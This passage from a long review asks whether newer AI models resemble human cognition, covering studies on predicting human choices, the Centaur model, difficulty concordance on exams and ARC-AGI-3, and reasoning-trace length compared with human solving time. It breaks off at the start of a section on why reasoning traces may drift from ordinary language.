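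new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

β controls how closely the model must stay to its base version. Say a base model gives cooperation a probability of 60% and retaliation 40%, raters value cooperation one point more, and β is 0.5. The odds of cooperation rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and its probability becomes 92%. Retaliation falls to 8%, although people retaliate as often as before. The formula describes a model's own replies, however. That the same shift carries over to its expectations about someone else is an assumption, though the game results are consistent with it.

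Base models may predict the later rounds better simply because they are better at continuing a pattern, since the transcript contains the person's earlier moves from the second round on. In that case, their advantage wouldn't show that they are especially good at predicting the effects of grudges or bluffing. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which aspect of repeated play gives base models their advantage. In addition, their participants played against language models, mostly without being told so, and people might develop different habits when playing each other.

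The lottery result seems to contradict Binz and colleagues, who found that post-training made predictions worse in every domain, including risky choice, but the two studies score models differently. The lottery study uses correlation, which largely ignores overconfidence, whereas Binz and colleagues use NLL, which penalizes it. If 40%, 50% and 60% of people accept three gambles, a model that gives probabilities of 0.90, 0.94 and 0.98 has a perfect correlation but a very poor NLL. The lottery study also compares models with the average choice of about 30 people on each problem, while Binz and colleagues score predictions of each individual response in Psych-201. Post-trained models could therefore rank gambles by their appeal more accurately than base models and still be worse at predicting a particular person's next choice.

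### Predicting the answers of groups

Post-trained models look better again when researchers ask them to describe a group. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets of survey questions, moral dilemmas, gambles and personality tests, with participants from more than 130 countries. A model has to predict what share of a group chose each option. Its score compares its error with that of a guess that gives every option an equal share:

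*S* = 100 × (1 − distance from people to model / distance from people to equal guess)

The distance is the share of answers that would have to move to make two distributions match. If people split 70–30, an equal guess is off by 0.20. A model that predicts 80–20 is off by 0.10 and scores 50. One that predicts 90–10 scores 0, and one that predicts 99–1 scores −45. (The study divides by the average distance for the whole dataset, so that an evenly split question doesn't mean dividing by zero.)

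The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Within model families, scores rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of parameters was multiplied by a given factor. Across eight models, scores had a correlation of 0.94 with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, but only 0.48 with competition mathematics. Eight models are too few to put much weight on the exact correlations, but a model probably needs to know a lot about the world to guess how Kenyans or Chileans answered a survey.

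Extra reasoning before answering made almost no difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell slightly to 39.5 with extended reasoning, while o4-mini's rose from 27.8 to 29.0 with more reasoning effort. Hu and colleagues suspect that deliberate reasoning is a poor match for people's quick judgements. Models were better at predicting stated opinions than choices, such as which gamble to take. They did worst on tests of manipulativeness, belief in conspiracy theories and sense of humour, often worse than the equal guess. Developers train assistants away from the first two, so the poor scores on those tests look like the normative bias that Shapira and colleagues describe.

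Hu and colleagues found that larger instruction-tuned models predicted people's answers better than their base versions did. Qwen2.5-72B scored 13.3 as a base model and 27.6 after instruction tuning, although its base version was the best predictor in Psych-201. However, the two versions were tested differently. Hu and colleagues took a base model's answer from the probabilities it gave to each option, as in Psych-201, but asked instruction-tuned models to write out percentages. They chose the method that suited each kind of model, and instruction-tuned models did much worse when scored on their probabilities. Meister and colleagues had also found that models were better at describing a distribution than at producing one. Post-training can therefore improve a model's descriptions of how people answer while making its own answers less like theirs.

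The benefit of instruction tuning depended on how much people disagreed. Across 13 pairs of models, tuning produced gains of up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone gave the same answer. The gain shrank steadily as opinions became more divided, and became a loss on the most divided questions. For a yes-or-no question, the gain would turn into a loss at a split of about 76–24. Hu and colleagues attribute the loss to training that favours a single best reply over a range of acceptable ones.

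Base models may beat assistants on divided questions partly because they lack information about how people answered. A model with no such information will spread its probability widely, which is nearly right when people are evenly split. It can therefore beat an assistant on these questions without having any more information about people. The best base model in the study scored 15.9, not far above a guess that gives every answer equal probability.

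*SimBench* includes models only up to the first half of 2025. *CogGym*, a set of 258 experiments that Wu and colleagues released in September 2026, covers models from April 2024 to April 2026. Newer models matched people better, but they also tended to be larger. Among open-weight models, the match correlated with size at about 0.8 for text and video. The commercial models in the study are all post-trained, so the improvement supports the possibility that assistants are becoming more human-like on average even while the gap between base and post-trained models widens.

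Progress was much slower than in mathematics and programming, where scores rose from mediocre to nearly perfect over the same period. Wu and colleagues suggest that developers can generate endless checkable problems in those fields, but have no comparable way to train a model on how much blame people assign after an accident. Models matched people least well in physical reasoning, such as judging how objects will move. Even within one topic, the same model could match people almost perfectly in one experiment and hardly at all in another.

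A model that is better than people at a task will give different answers for that reason alone. This is one explanation for the decline in reading and vision, but Wu and colleagues argue that it doesn't explain the shortfall here. In the 11 experiments whose papers reported accuracy, people averaged 79% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 73%, and the model matched people best where its accuracy was highest relative to theirs. These results don't show what happens once a model outperforms people. If models first become more like people as they improve and later become less like them, these experiments would belong to the first stage, but 11 experiments are limited evidence even for that.

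Two further checks strengthen the evidence for this shortfall. Wu and colleagues repeated 15 experiments with 521 new participants, whose average answers matched the original ones far better than Gemini's did (an R² of 0.84 against 0.62), so unreliable human data can't account for the shortfall. They also asked models to name the published paper behind each experiment. Gemini identified 29 of 175, but how well it recalled a title was not significantly linked to how well it matched people. Recognising a study doesn't seem to have helped much, although a model could learn a paper's results without remembering its title.

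### Training a model on human choices

Binz and colleagues' result concerns the post-training that developers use now. To find out whether any further training would make models less like humans, they also tested Centaur, a model trained on the human responses in Psych-101. On Psych-201 tasks outside its training data, Centaur predicted people better than it had before that training, with an average *d* of 0.28. The standard error was 0.10, so the true value could plausibly lie between about 0.1 and 0.5. Even the lower figure is a gain, whereas ordinary post-training produced a loss. The loss therefore comes from what developers reward rather than from further training in itself.

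Binz, Akata and colleagues built Centaur from Llama 3.1 70B (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). They left the original parameters unchanged and added small sets of new ones at every layer, amounting to 0.15% of the original number. They trained only these additions, and penalised the model only for errors in predicting people's responses, not the rest of the transcript. Training took about five days on a single processor.

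On participants it had not seen, Centaur's NLL was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama. That is like raising the typical probability of a correct prediction from 56% to 64%. The difference has a *d* of only 0.20, so even a "small" effect can be a meaningful improvement on this kind of data. In all but one experiment, Centaur also beat the specialised formulas that psychologists had developed for particular tasks, which had an average NLL of 0.56.

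Centaur's creators then tested it on tasks less like its training data. In the *two-step task*, a participant picks a spaceship that usually flies to a certain planet, then asks an alien there for treasure. Psychologists use it to see whether people plan ahead or repeat whatever earned a reward last time. Centaur still predicted people's choices well when magic carpets replaced the spaceships (0.51, compared with Llama's 0.63; lower is better). It also predicted people better than Llama did on a gambling task with three options instead of two (0.42 and 0.62), and on questions from a law school admission test (1.65 and 1.92), although its training data contained no logical reasoning.

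Critics doubt that Centaur predicts people's choices by representing the task. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu attribute much of its advantage over the psychologists' formulas to patterns across successive choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last response. Centaur still outperformed the formulas when Xie and Zhu removed the task. On other tasks, it did worse than the formulas when they removed the history of choices.

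Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where its predictions had been best. In one test they deleted the instructions, and in another they replaced them with an order to always answer J. Both times, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised formulas did on all four tasks. When they deleted everything except the choices, it still did better on two. They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't understand the instructions.

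The order to answer J is a weaker test than it seems, because the transcript that followed came from a real participant who had never received that order and kept pressing other keys. A psychologist asked to predict this person's next choice would soon ignore the order too. A model that behaved like a participant should obey it, but Centaur's training rewards prediction. Centaur also predicted people significantly better with the original instructions than with any of the altered versions, so it makes some use of them. The criticism based on the versions with missing text is harder to rebut, because they show that much of what Centaur predicts on these tasks doesn't depend on knowing what the task is.

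Critics also object that Centaur lacks human limits. A news article in *Science* (2025) reports criticism that it can recall far more digits than people can and respond faster than they can. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that the model lacks even the most basic constraints on human thought, so it behaves in wildly implausible ways when an experimenter changes a task or gives absurd instructions. It adds that even successful prediction wouldn't explain human thinking.

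Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, question whether Centaur needed training on human choices to predict them well. They gave other language models retrieved information about the structure of the two-step task, without training them on the task. These models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Since differently trained systems can make similar predictions, Da Pelo and colleagues argue that human-like output is not enough to infer a human-like mechanism. However, their comparison covers only one task and doesn't explain Centaur's gains on the new tasks in Psych-201.

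Centaur's gains were limited on *SimBench*, which consists mostly of surveys and judgements unlike the laboratory tasks in Psych-101. It scored 8.5, better than the base version of Llama but well below the 16.6 of the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Instruction tuning helped most where people agreed, while Centaur kept more of the base model's ability to represent disagreement. Hu and colleagues expect the best simulators to combine these strengths. Binz and colleagues likewise call for post-training that keeps a model useful without making it a worse predictor of people. Centaur's success doesn't establish that one model can do both, because its training rewarded only predicting human responses.

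## Whether models find hard what people find hard

*Difficulty concordance* is the degree to which models fail most often on the questions that people fail most often. It affects how well users can anticipate a model's failures. Measuring it is a simpler test of similarity than predicting each answer a person gives.

To measure concordance, researchers rank questions by how hard they are for people and check whether a model succeeds less often on the harder ones. Human difficulty can mean the share of people who get a question wrong, the time people need to solve it, or how hard people expect it to be.

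### Equal scores, opposite failures

Suppose two models take the same ten-question exam:

| People who fail the question | 5% | 15% | 25% | 35% | 45% | 55% | 65% | 75% | 85% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | right | right | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Model B | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | right | right | right | right |

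Models A and B both score 70%, but Model A fails the questions that most people fail, while Model B fails the ones that most people get right. Researchers can measure this difference by fitting a straight line that predicts a model's failures from people's failure rates. The slope is 1.27 for Model A and −1.27 for Model B. It would be 1 for a model that failed each question exactly as often as people do, and about 0 for a model whose failures were unrelated to how hard people find the questions.

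The slope also depends on how often the model fails. If people's failure rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100% and a model fails a fraction *e* of the questions, its slope can't exceed

6 × *e* × (1 − *e*)

This limit is 1.26 for a model that fails 30% of the questions, 0.54 for one that fails 10% and 0.06 for one that fails 1%. It is just as low for models that fail almost all the questions. The slope can therefore rise and then fall across successive models, like κ in image recognition, even if every model fails the hardest questions first.

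### Large models and easy questions

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. Ten were from OpenAI's GPT family, ten from Meta's LLaMA family and twelve from BLOOM, a family built by an open scientific collaboration. The models did sums, solved anagrams, answered questions about cities and science, and edited or reformatted text.

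For most of these tasks, Zhou and colleagues estimated human difficulty from a simple property of each item, such as the number of carries in a sum, the number of letters in an anagram, or how little known a city is. They chose the properties that best matched the difficulty people reported in a survey, then converted them to a scale from 0 to 100 that gives the percentage of people expected to fail. Turning "efe" into "fee" scores 18, and unscrambling "acknowledgements" scores 97. Science questions already had human difficulty ratings. The scale suits a study of what users expect, but it mostly reflects how hard people think an item is rather than a measured failure rate.

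For almost every model and task, success rates fell as items got harder. But the larger and more heavily post-trained models failed some of the easiest items. No LLaMA model got 60% right at the lowest level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on items of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

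A model's success rate can closely follow how hard questions are for people, even if there is no range of questions on which users can rely on the model. If its success rate falls steadily from 60% on the easiest items to 10% on the hardest, the rank correlation with difficulty is perfect, but the model still fails four in ten of the easiest items. Zhou and colleagues therefore measured concordance by how close a model came to succeeding on every item up to some level of difficulty and failing every item above it. By this measure, post-trained models were less concordant than base models. But this pattern describes a predictable tool better than it describes a person, because people also get some easy questions wrong, and a group's average success usually falls gradually as difficulty rises.

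Post-training also changed how models failed. Early models often gave no usable answer, while later ones gave a plausible wrong one. In a second survey, people checking the models' answers often accepted wrong ones, and were reasonably reliable only on easy sums and a wider range of anagrams. The study left out models that use sophisticated reasoning techniques, so its findings apply to an earlier period.

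### Newer models and exam candidates

Exam results measure human difficulty better, because they show how many candidates failed each question. Park, Kim and Kim (*KCSAT-ML*, 2026) collected 339 mathematics questions from South Korea's college entrance exam, with failure rates based on hundreds of thousands of candidates. They removed the answer options from the multiple-choice questions so that models couldn't guess, which makes those questions somewhat harder for models than they were for students.

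Students' failure rates explained 27% of the variation in models' average accuracy across questions when the models used little or no reasoning, and 18% when they reasoned at length. The points examiners assigned to each question, which are meant to reflect its difficulty, explained only 15% and 5%. Students' results therefore predict what models find hard better than the points do, but they leave most of the variation unexplained. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* reports a similarly moderate match, with rank correlations of 0.32 and 0.33 between student and model difficulty on more than 3,200 questions from each of two exams.

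Park and colleagues also fitted a line for each model, as in the ten-question example.

| Model | Slope with little or no reasoning | Slope with extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| HCX-Seed-Omni-8B | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.74 | 0.14 |

Reasoning made the small models' pattern of failures more like the students' and the large models' pattern less like it. Much of this must come from changes in accuracy. The small models failed too many questions to have a steep slope until reasoning helped them with the easier ones. GPT-5.1 got 93% right with extended reasoning, and on evenly spread questions a model with that score can't have a slope above about 0.4. Its slope was only 0.14, though, so its remaining mistakes were probably not all on the hardest questions. Gemini 3 Pro Preview got 99.4% right, so there are only about two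 mistakes to compare.

To avoid this dependence on accuracy, Park and colleagues devised a score called *Difficulty-aligned Reasoning Gain* (DRG). They measure how often a model does worse than the students, separately for easy questions, which at most 50% of students failed, and hard ones, which at least 76% failed. DRG is the drop in this rate that reasoning produces on hard questions minus the drop it produces on easy ones. If reasoning cuts the rate from 90% to 10% on hard questions and from 80% to 20% on easy ones, DRG is 80 − 60 = 20.

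DRG does not consistently rise or fall across generations. It rose from −4.0 in Claude Sonnet 4 to 24.3 in Sonnet 4.5, and from −4.0 in GPT-5 to 18.0 in GPT-5.1, but was 15.1 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and −3.4 in Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The two Gemini models are hard to compare because the later one did some reasoning in its baseline condition.

A high DRG is also doubtful evidence that a model's mistakes fall on the questions people find hard, though Park and colleagues present it that way. DRG is better understood as a measure of where reasoning helps. Among the 17 model families that Park and colleagues could test with reasoning fully off, a higher DRG went with a larger fall in the slope (a correlation of −0.81). When reasoning helps a model most on hard questions, fewer of its mistakes remain there, so its failures follow human difficulty less closely.

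Reasoning sometimes caused mistakes on easier questions. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B correctly answered a question that 38% of students had failed. With more reasoning, it wrote derivations of 3,000 to 4,000 tokens and got the wrong answer in all five attempts. Among the 204 questions that fewer than 60% of students failed, reasoning turned a right answer into a wrong one on only 2% to 5%, depending on the model. Students who know how to solve a problem can also talk themselves out of the right answer, so these mistakes don't clearly distinguish models from people.

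Larger models aren't necessarily better at judging what people find hard, either. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that larger models agreed more with each other about the difficulty of exam questions, but their estimates didn't reliably match students' results any better. The study attributes this partly to models being unable to set aside what they know when they simulate a weak student. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) found that how much human graders agreed with each other on a short-answer question didn't predict how well models graded it. Human graders may disagree because the marking instructions are vague, while a model may misgrade an answer because of a child's spelling.

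### The same problem in words and in pictures

Some tasks are easy for nearly everyone but hard for models because of their form. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) gave parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard intelligence test, to six models from the GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3 period. Psychologists have given the test to large samples of people, so each score corresponds to a percentile.

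Five of the six models scored at or above the 99th percentile on verbal comprehension, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored at the 82nd. All six scored above the 99th on working memory. On perceptual reasoning, which includes completing visual patterns and spotting what is missing from a picture, five scored below the 1st percentile and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored at the 10th. People's scores on the different parts tend to rise and fall together, so a gap this large would be extremely unusual in a person.

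The models had scored at the top of some scales and the bottom of others, so the test couldn't track later progress. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote 428 new items of a similar kind, many harder than anything in the human test. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on some of the tasks for six Gemini models, in order of release.

| Gemini model | Balance puzzles in words | Balance puzzles in pictures | Completing a visual pattern | Finding what is missing from a picture | Reversing a string of digits |
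|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Flash | 46 | 31 | 29 | 53 | 39 |
| 1.5 Pro | 62 | 28 | 36 | 55 | 56 |
| 2.5 Flash | 87 | 69 | 53 | 53 | 67 |
| 2.5 Pro | 90 | 69 | 62 | 63 | 89 |
| 3.0 Flash | 95 | 92 | 84 | 69 | 100 |
| 3.1 Pro | 97 | 97 | 80 | 80 | 100 |

The balance puzzles offer the cleanest comparison. Each puzzle describes or shows balanced scales, such as three triangles against three crosses, and the model must work out what would balance another scale. The word and picture versions use the same mathematical framework, so the large early gaps between scores on the two versions suggest that the models had more trouble with the pictures than with the algebra. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues conclude that the design of these models favours reasoning in language, and that more data and computation may not be enough to overcome this. Their newest results are evidence against that conclusion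 for this task, because Gemini 3.1 Pro got 38 of 39 puzzles right in both forms. Models improved much more slowly at finding what is missing from a picture.

These scores don't show whether Gemini is becoming more like people. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues set the new scale by comparing models with other models, so the scores can show uneven progress but not how much a model differs from people. On some tasks, higher scores must mean less similarity, because no unaided person could get every item right. The human test of reversing digits stops at eight, while the new memory tests go up to 1,600.

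### How long a task takes people

Another way to rank tasks is by how long they take people. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has found that tasks that take people longer are harder for models. This is consistent with the failures on easy items, because models can do much better overall on tasks that take people seconds than on tasks that take hours, and still fail some of the short ones.

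Solving time and failure rate can also rank tasks differently. Copying out a 500-digit number takes a person several minutes but is easy. The puzzle about the potato and the camera takes seconds, but many people get it wrong. A model that made human-like errors would fail the puzzle and copy the number correctly, which is the opposite of what solving time would predict.

The ARC-AGI puzzles fit the rule about time in one comparison and break it in another. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds on a typical ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds on one from ARC-AGI-2. The best systems in the foundation's 2024 contest solved 53.5% of the private tasks in the first version. In 2025, despite another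 year of progress, the winning entry solved only 24% in the second.

ARC-AGI-3, the third version, is an exception to the rule that tasks that take people longer are harder for models. Most of its games take people only a few minutes, but in March 2026 no leading model scored above 0.50%. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credited GPT-5.6 Sol with solving an open problem in mathematics, the cycle double cover conjecture, although the model had scored only 7.8% on these games. Judged by human solving time, the games should have been easier for it than the conjecture.

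### From 0.50% to 62.7% in six months

Each ARC-AGI-3 game is a series of levels on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or select a cell. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan.

The score compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline, which comes from the middle-ranked of the testers who finished the level:

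level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

A model that finishes a level in twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. A model scores nothing for an unfinished level, and later levels count for more. The efficiency ratio can't exceed 1.15, so a model that is far more efficient than people gets little extra credit.

In March, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%, on the games held back for testing commercial models. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the same kind of harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. The model scored 99.9% with a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own methods for preserving the model's earlier reasoning.

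ARC Prize also states that humans can solve 100% of the games, but that figure isn't comparable to the models' scores. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation accepted it if at least two of them finished every level, although six or more finished many games. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, which are easier than the ones used for the official scores. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but anyone who doesn't finish a game must lose points under this formula. Astra's 62.7% may therefore already be above the average tester's score.

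The test conditions caused part of the original gap. According to OpenAI, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn from only its past moves and brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest moves when the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older material, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. A person who forgot their plan after every move would also play badly. But memory doesn't explain all of the improvement, because Astra scored 62.7% on the harness that keeps only the notes a model saves.

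A model can score near the human level without learning the games as people do. With OpenAI's memory methods, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Because the scoring limits extra credit, a player this efficient scores about the same as one that matches the baseline exactly. Judged by number of actions, a model that needs half as many as people is no more human-like than one that needs twice as many. A successor more efficient than Astra would be even less like people on this measure.

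Astra's notes give a limited view of how it plays. It wrote down objects, rules and plans in its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", where the first number in each step identifies a mechanism by its colour. ARC Prize regards this as a compact symbolic model of the game. People also invent shorthand, but the human testers had no scratch pad, so they left no comparable record of their methods.

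ARC Prize found that once a leading model works out the rules of a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize hadn't expected this change, having thought that models might solve the games but need far more exploration than people. The model's failures are therefore closer to all or nothing, but people may fail the same way if they never work out what the goal is.

Researchers could use the human tests to measure directly whether Astra and people find the same levels hard. They could rank the levels by how many testers failed to finish them, then check whether Astra lost points on the same levels. This would have to use the results from when Astra scored 62.7%, because at 99.9% it has almost no failures to compare.

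## Reasoning models: time spent and the language of thought

People's solving times were a poor guide to which ARC-AGI games models would fail. Researchers can also compare those times with the length of the steps a reasoning model writes out before it answers. That length shows how the model spreads its work across problems, and the content of the steps looks like a record of its thinking. Binz and colleagues found that post-training for reasoning makes models worse at predicting people's responses, but such a model could still write the most on the problems that take people longest.

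### Tokens and seconds

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) tested this with the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They gave people and the model the same seven types of problem, including sums, intuitive reasoning and ARC's coloured grids. They timed the people but counted the tokens in the model's reasoning traces, because a model's speed depends more on its hardware than on how much work a problem takes (MIT News, *The cost of thinking*).

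Within each type of problem, they asked whether, for example, sums that take people longer also get longer traces from the model. Across types, they asked whether grid puzzles take both people and the model longer than sums do on average. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives the average correlation within types as 0.57 and the correlation across types as 0.97. Sums took people the least time and the model the fewest tokens, and grid puzzles took the most of both.

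The 0.97 correlation is based on only seven points, and the problem types differ so much that many measures of effort would put them in a similar order. The 0.57 correlation is more informative. It means that trace length accounts for roughly a third of the variation in people's times on problems of the same type. DeepSeek didn't train R1 to write longer traces on problems that take people longer, so this convergence was unintended. De Varda and colleagues found the same pattern in five other models with openly published parameters.

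A model could get this result by learning which problems look hard. For example, some forms of syllogism are harder than others, and a model might write more whenever it recognises a hard form. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) therefore uses problems whose form reveals less about their difficulty. Each gives the beginning and end of a short story and asks which of two events better explains what happened in between. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and the performers later have to pretend that something was part of the act. The solver must decide whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or his phone rang during a performance, which is the official answer.

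Arthur gave 160 of these problems to 120 people, 40 to each person. Longer problems take longer to read, so Arthur removed the effect of length before comparing how long people took with how many tokens the models used.

| Model | Correlation with people's times |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.30 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.26 |
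| Qwen3-32B | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (not a reasoning model) | 0.20 |

DeepSeek-V3, R1's counterpart without the reasoning training, had the weakest match, but its difference from R1 was not statistically significant. So these problems give little evidence that reasoning training brought the model's effort closer to people's. The larger model did better in both the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 families, though part of that may be noise. When Arthur averaged the lengths from 25 runs of GPT-OSS-20B with more randomness, its correlation rose to 0.55, the same as the larger model's in a single run.

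The models also tended to fail where people failed. People were right 82.5% of the time on the problems R1 got right and 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong. Guessing would score 50%. Arthur takes these shared errors as a sign that the models were reasoning rather than recalling answers from their training data. However, the figures imply that R1 missed only about 17 problems, and if people are evenly split on a problem, the official answer may be debatable. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports a related result for everyday reasoning, where people were less accurate on the items where R1 wrote more.

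### What shared difficulty can show

Quicksort and Mergesort sort in different ways, but both take longer on longer lists, so their times would correlate strongly across lists of different lengths. People and models could likewise both need longer for problems with more steps, even if they do different things at each step. Dujmović, a critic of de Varda and colleagues, made this objection by comparing a bird with a car. Hu and Wang report that de Varda and colleagues, in their replies, defended the correlation as a fact about behaviour and didn't claim that it reveals a shared algorithm.

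A match between models and people is stronger evidence of a similar process if it includes quirks that the problem doesn't require. Hu and Wang looked for such a quirk in arithmetic. Carrying a digit reliably slowed people when sums were written in numerals, but not when they were written in words. GPT-OSS-120B also wrote reliably more when sums in numerals required carrying, while the smaller GPT-OSS-20B did not. This is only weak evidence that the larger model has a more human-like pattern, because an effect that is significant in one format but not the other may be about the same size in both.

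Another group of critics, Vankov and colleagues, suspected that the models had merely learned to be wordy. GPT-OSS-120B wrote long traces even for 2 + 2, and changing its "reasoning effort" setting made almost no difference to accuracy on five of six tasks. Hu and Wang tried three effort settings on two models and found nearly identical correlations with people's times at all three. They conclude that models learn during training how to divide their effort. But the setting hardly changed the length of the traces, so the experiment couldn't show much about what happens when a model actually thinks more or less.

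How developers teach a model to reason seems to matter more. They often make a cheaper reasoning model by *distillation*, in which a student model copies a teacher model's reasoning traces instead of learning to produce its own from rewards. Hu and Wang summarise an earlier study in which the average correlation with people's times fell from 0.64 in the teachers to 0.34 in the students, although the students' traces still looked like extended reasoning. A new generation could therefore become less like people in how it spends effort just because its developer switched to distillation.

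The length of a reasoning trace also depends on things other than difficulty. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that models wrote shorter traces for the same problems when these came with a long input or in the middle of a conversation. With a long input, one model mostly cut what it wrote after its first candidate answer. That text shrank by 36%, while the text before the answer shrank by only 12%. In *Performative Thinking*, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained networks from scratch on worked traces and called the link between trace length and problem complexity "brittle".

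### When people give up and models carry on

People and reasoning models can agree on which problems are hard and still respond to difficulty differently. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed de Varda and colleagues' data by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem. On the coloured grids, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed traces were longer than their successful ones.

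Records of people's actions on the grids suggest why. In the quickest quarter of failed attempts, people typically made 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. Many people apparently gave up early, while others worked hard and still failed. Failed model traces on the grids contained more expressions such as "wait" and "hmm" than successful traces of the same length.

People and models differed in a similar way in intuitive reasoning, though the human result was not statistically significant. In a third task, about relations between things, the models' pattern reversed depending on the analysis, and each model had made only five to eight errors. The data also contain only one attempt by each model at each problem, so Wang was comparing different models, and a model that found a particular grid unusually confusing might both write more and fail. This can't fully explain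 the contrast, since people who find a grid confusing should also be slower and fail more, yet their failures were shorter.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what characters in a story believe. On the most complex set, errors also clustered in extremely long responses.

Difficulty alone doesn't determine how long people think. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues, 2025) reports that, across more than 12 million games, players spent more time on positions where further thought improved their choice more. Stronger players did this to a greater extent. Someone who abandons a hopeless puzzle may be following the same policy. To test whether models do too, researchers could stop a reasoning trace at different points and measure how much more text would have improved the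 answer. A correlation between a model's total tokens and the seconds people take can't show this.

### Closer to perfect play, further from people

*Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies to compare successive releases of reasoning models. It used 121 two-player board games, mostly new variants of noughts and crosses with different boards or winning conditions. About 20 people judged each game without playing it. They either predicted its outcome, which shows whether they thought it was fair, or rated how much fun it would be. Each model answered 20 times per game, and the researchers compared average answers.

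For 78 of the games, they could also estimate the result if both players played perfectly. People's predictions agreed with these estimates with an R² of 0.62.

| OpenAI model | Match with perfect play (R²) | Match with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, told to reason in steps | 0.38 | starting point |
| o1 | 0.50 | closer than GPT-4 |
| o3 | 0.71 | closer than GPT-4 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | less close than o3 |

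The match with people thus rose and then fell, while the match with perfect play kept improving. Some decline is unavoidable, because a model that judged every game perfectly would match people only as well as people match perfect play, which is 0.62. The noise ceiling for all 121 games was 0.82, and the reasoning models were approaching it. Any model above 0.62 must share some of people's misjudgements, and it would lose that part of the match if it stopped making them. So the reversal could have happened without GPT-5 adopting an alien way of thinking.

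The models' methods may also have changed. The predictions of o3 were close to those of a simple program that imitates novices with rules of thumb, while GPT-5's were close to those of a program that searches many possible continuations. Collins and colleagues could also instruct o3 to judge more like a perfect player, but had more trouble getting GPT-5 to judge like a novice. But the human participants were all new to the games. Experienced players might agree with GPT-5 more than novices do, which would make the change from o3 to GPT-5 a move from one kind of human judgement towards another.

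Ratings of fun showed no such pattern. Models that reasoned in writing matched people better than models that answered immediately, but more advanced reasoning models were not consistently better than less advanced ones. People disagree about what makes a game fun, and there is no perfect answer for models to approach.

The models' effort on these games was hard to predict. They used far fewer tokens to judge how fun a game was than how fair it was, although fun is the vaguer question. Games that differed more from ordinary noughts and crosses didn't get more tokens, and when judging fun, the models differed widely in which games they used more tokens on. This seems at odds with de Varda and colleagues' result, but Collins and colleagues didn't compare tokens with how long people took. The games are also much more alike than sums and coloured grids are, so there is less variation in difficulty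 for trace length to reflect.

### Why traces can stop being readable

Training on outcomes rewards only the answer, so it does not keep the reasoning trace in the ordinary language that the base model learned. A trace that mixes English and Chinese gets the same reward as one in plain English if it leads to the right answer as often.

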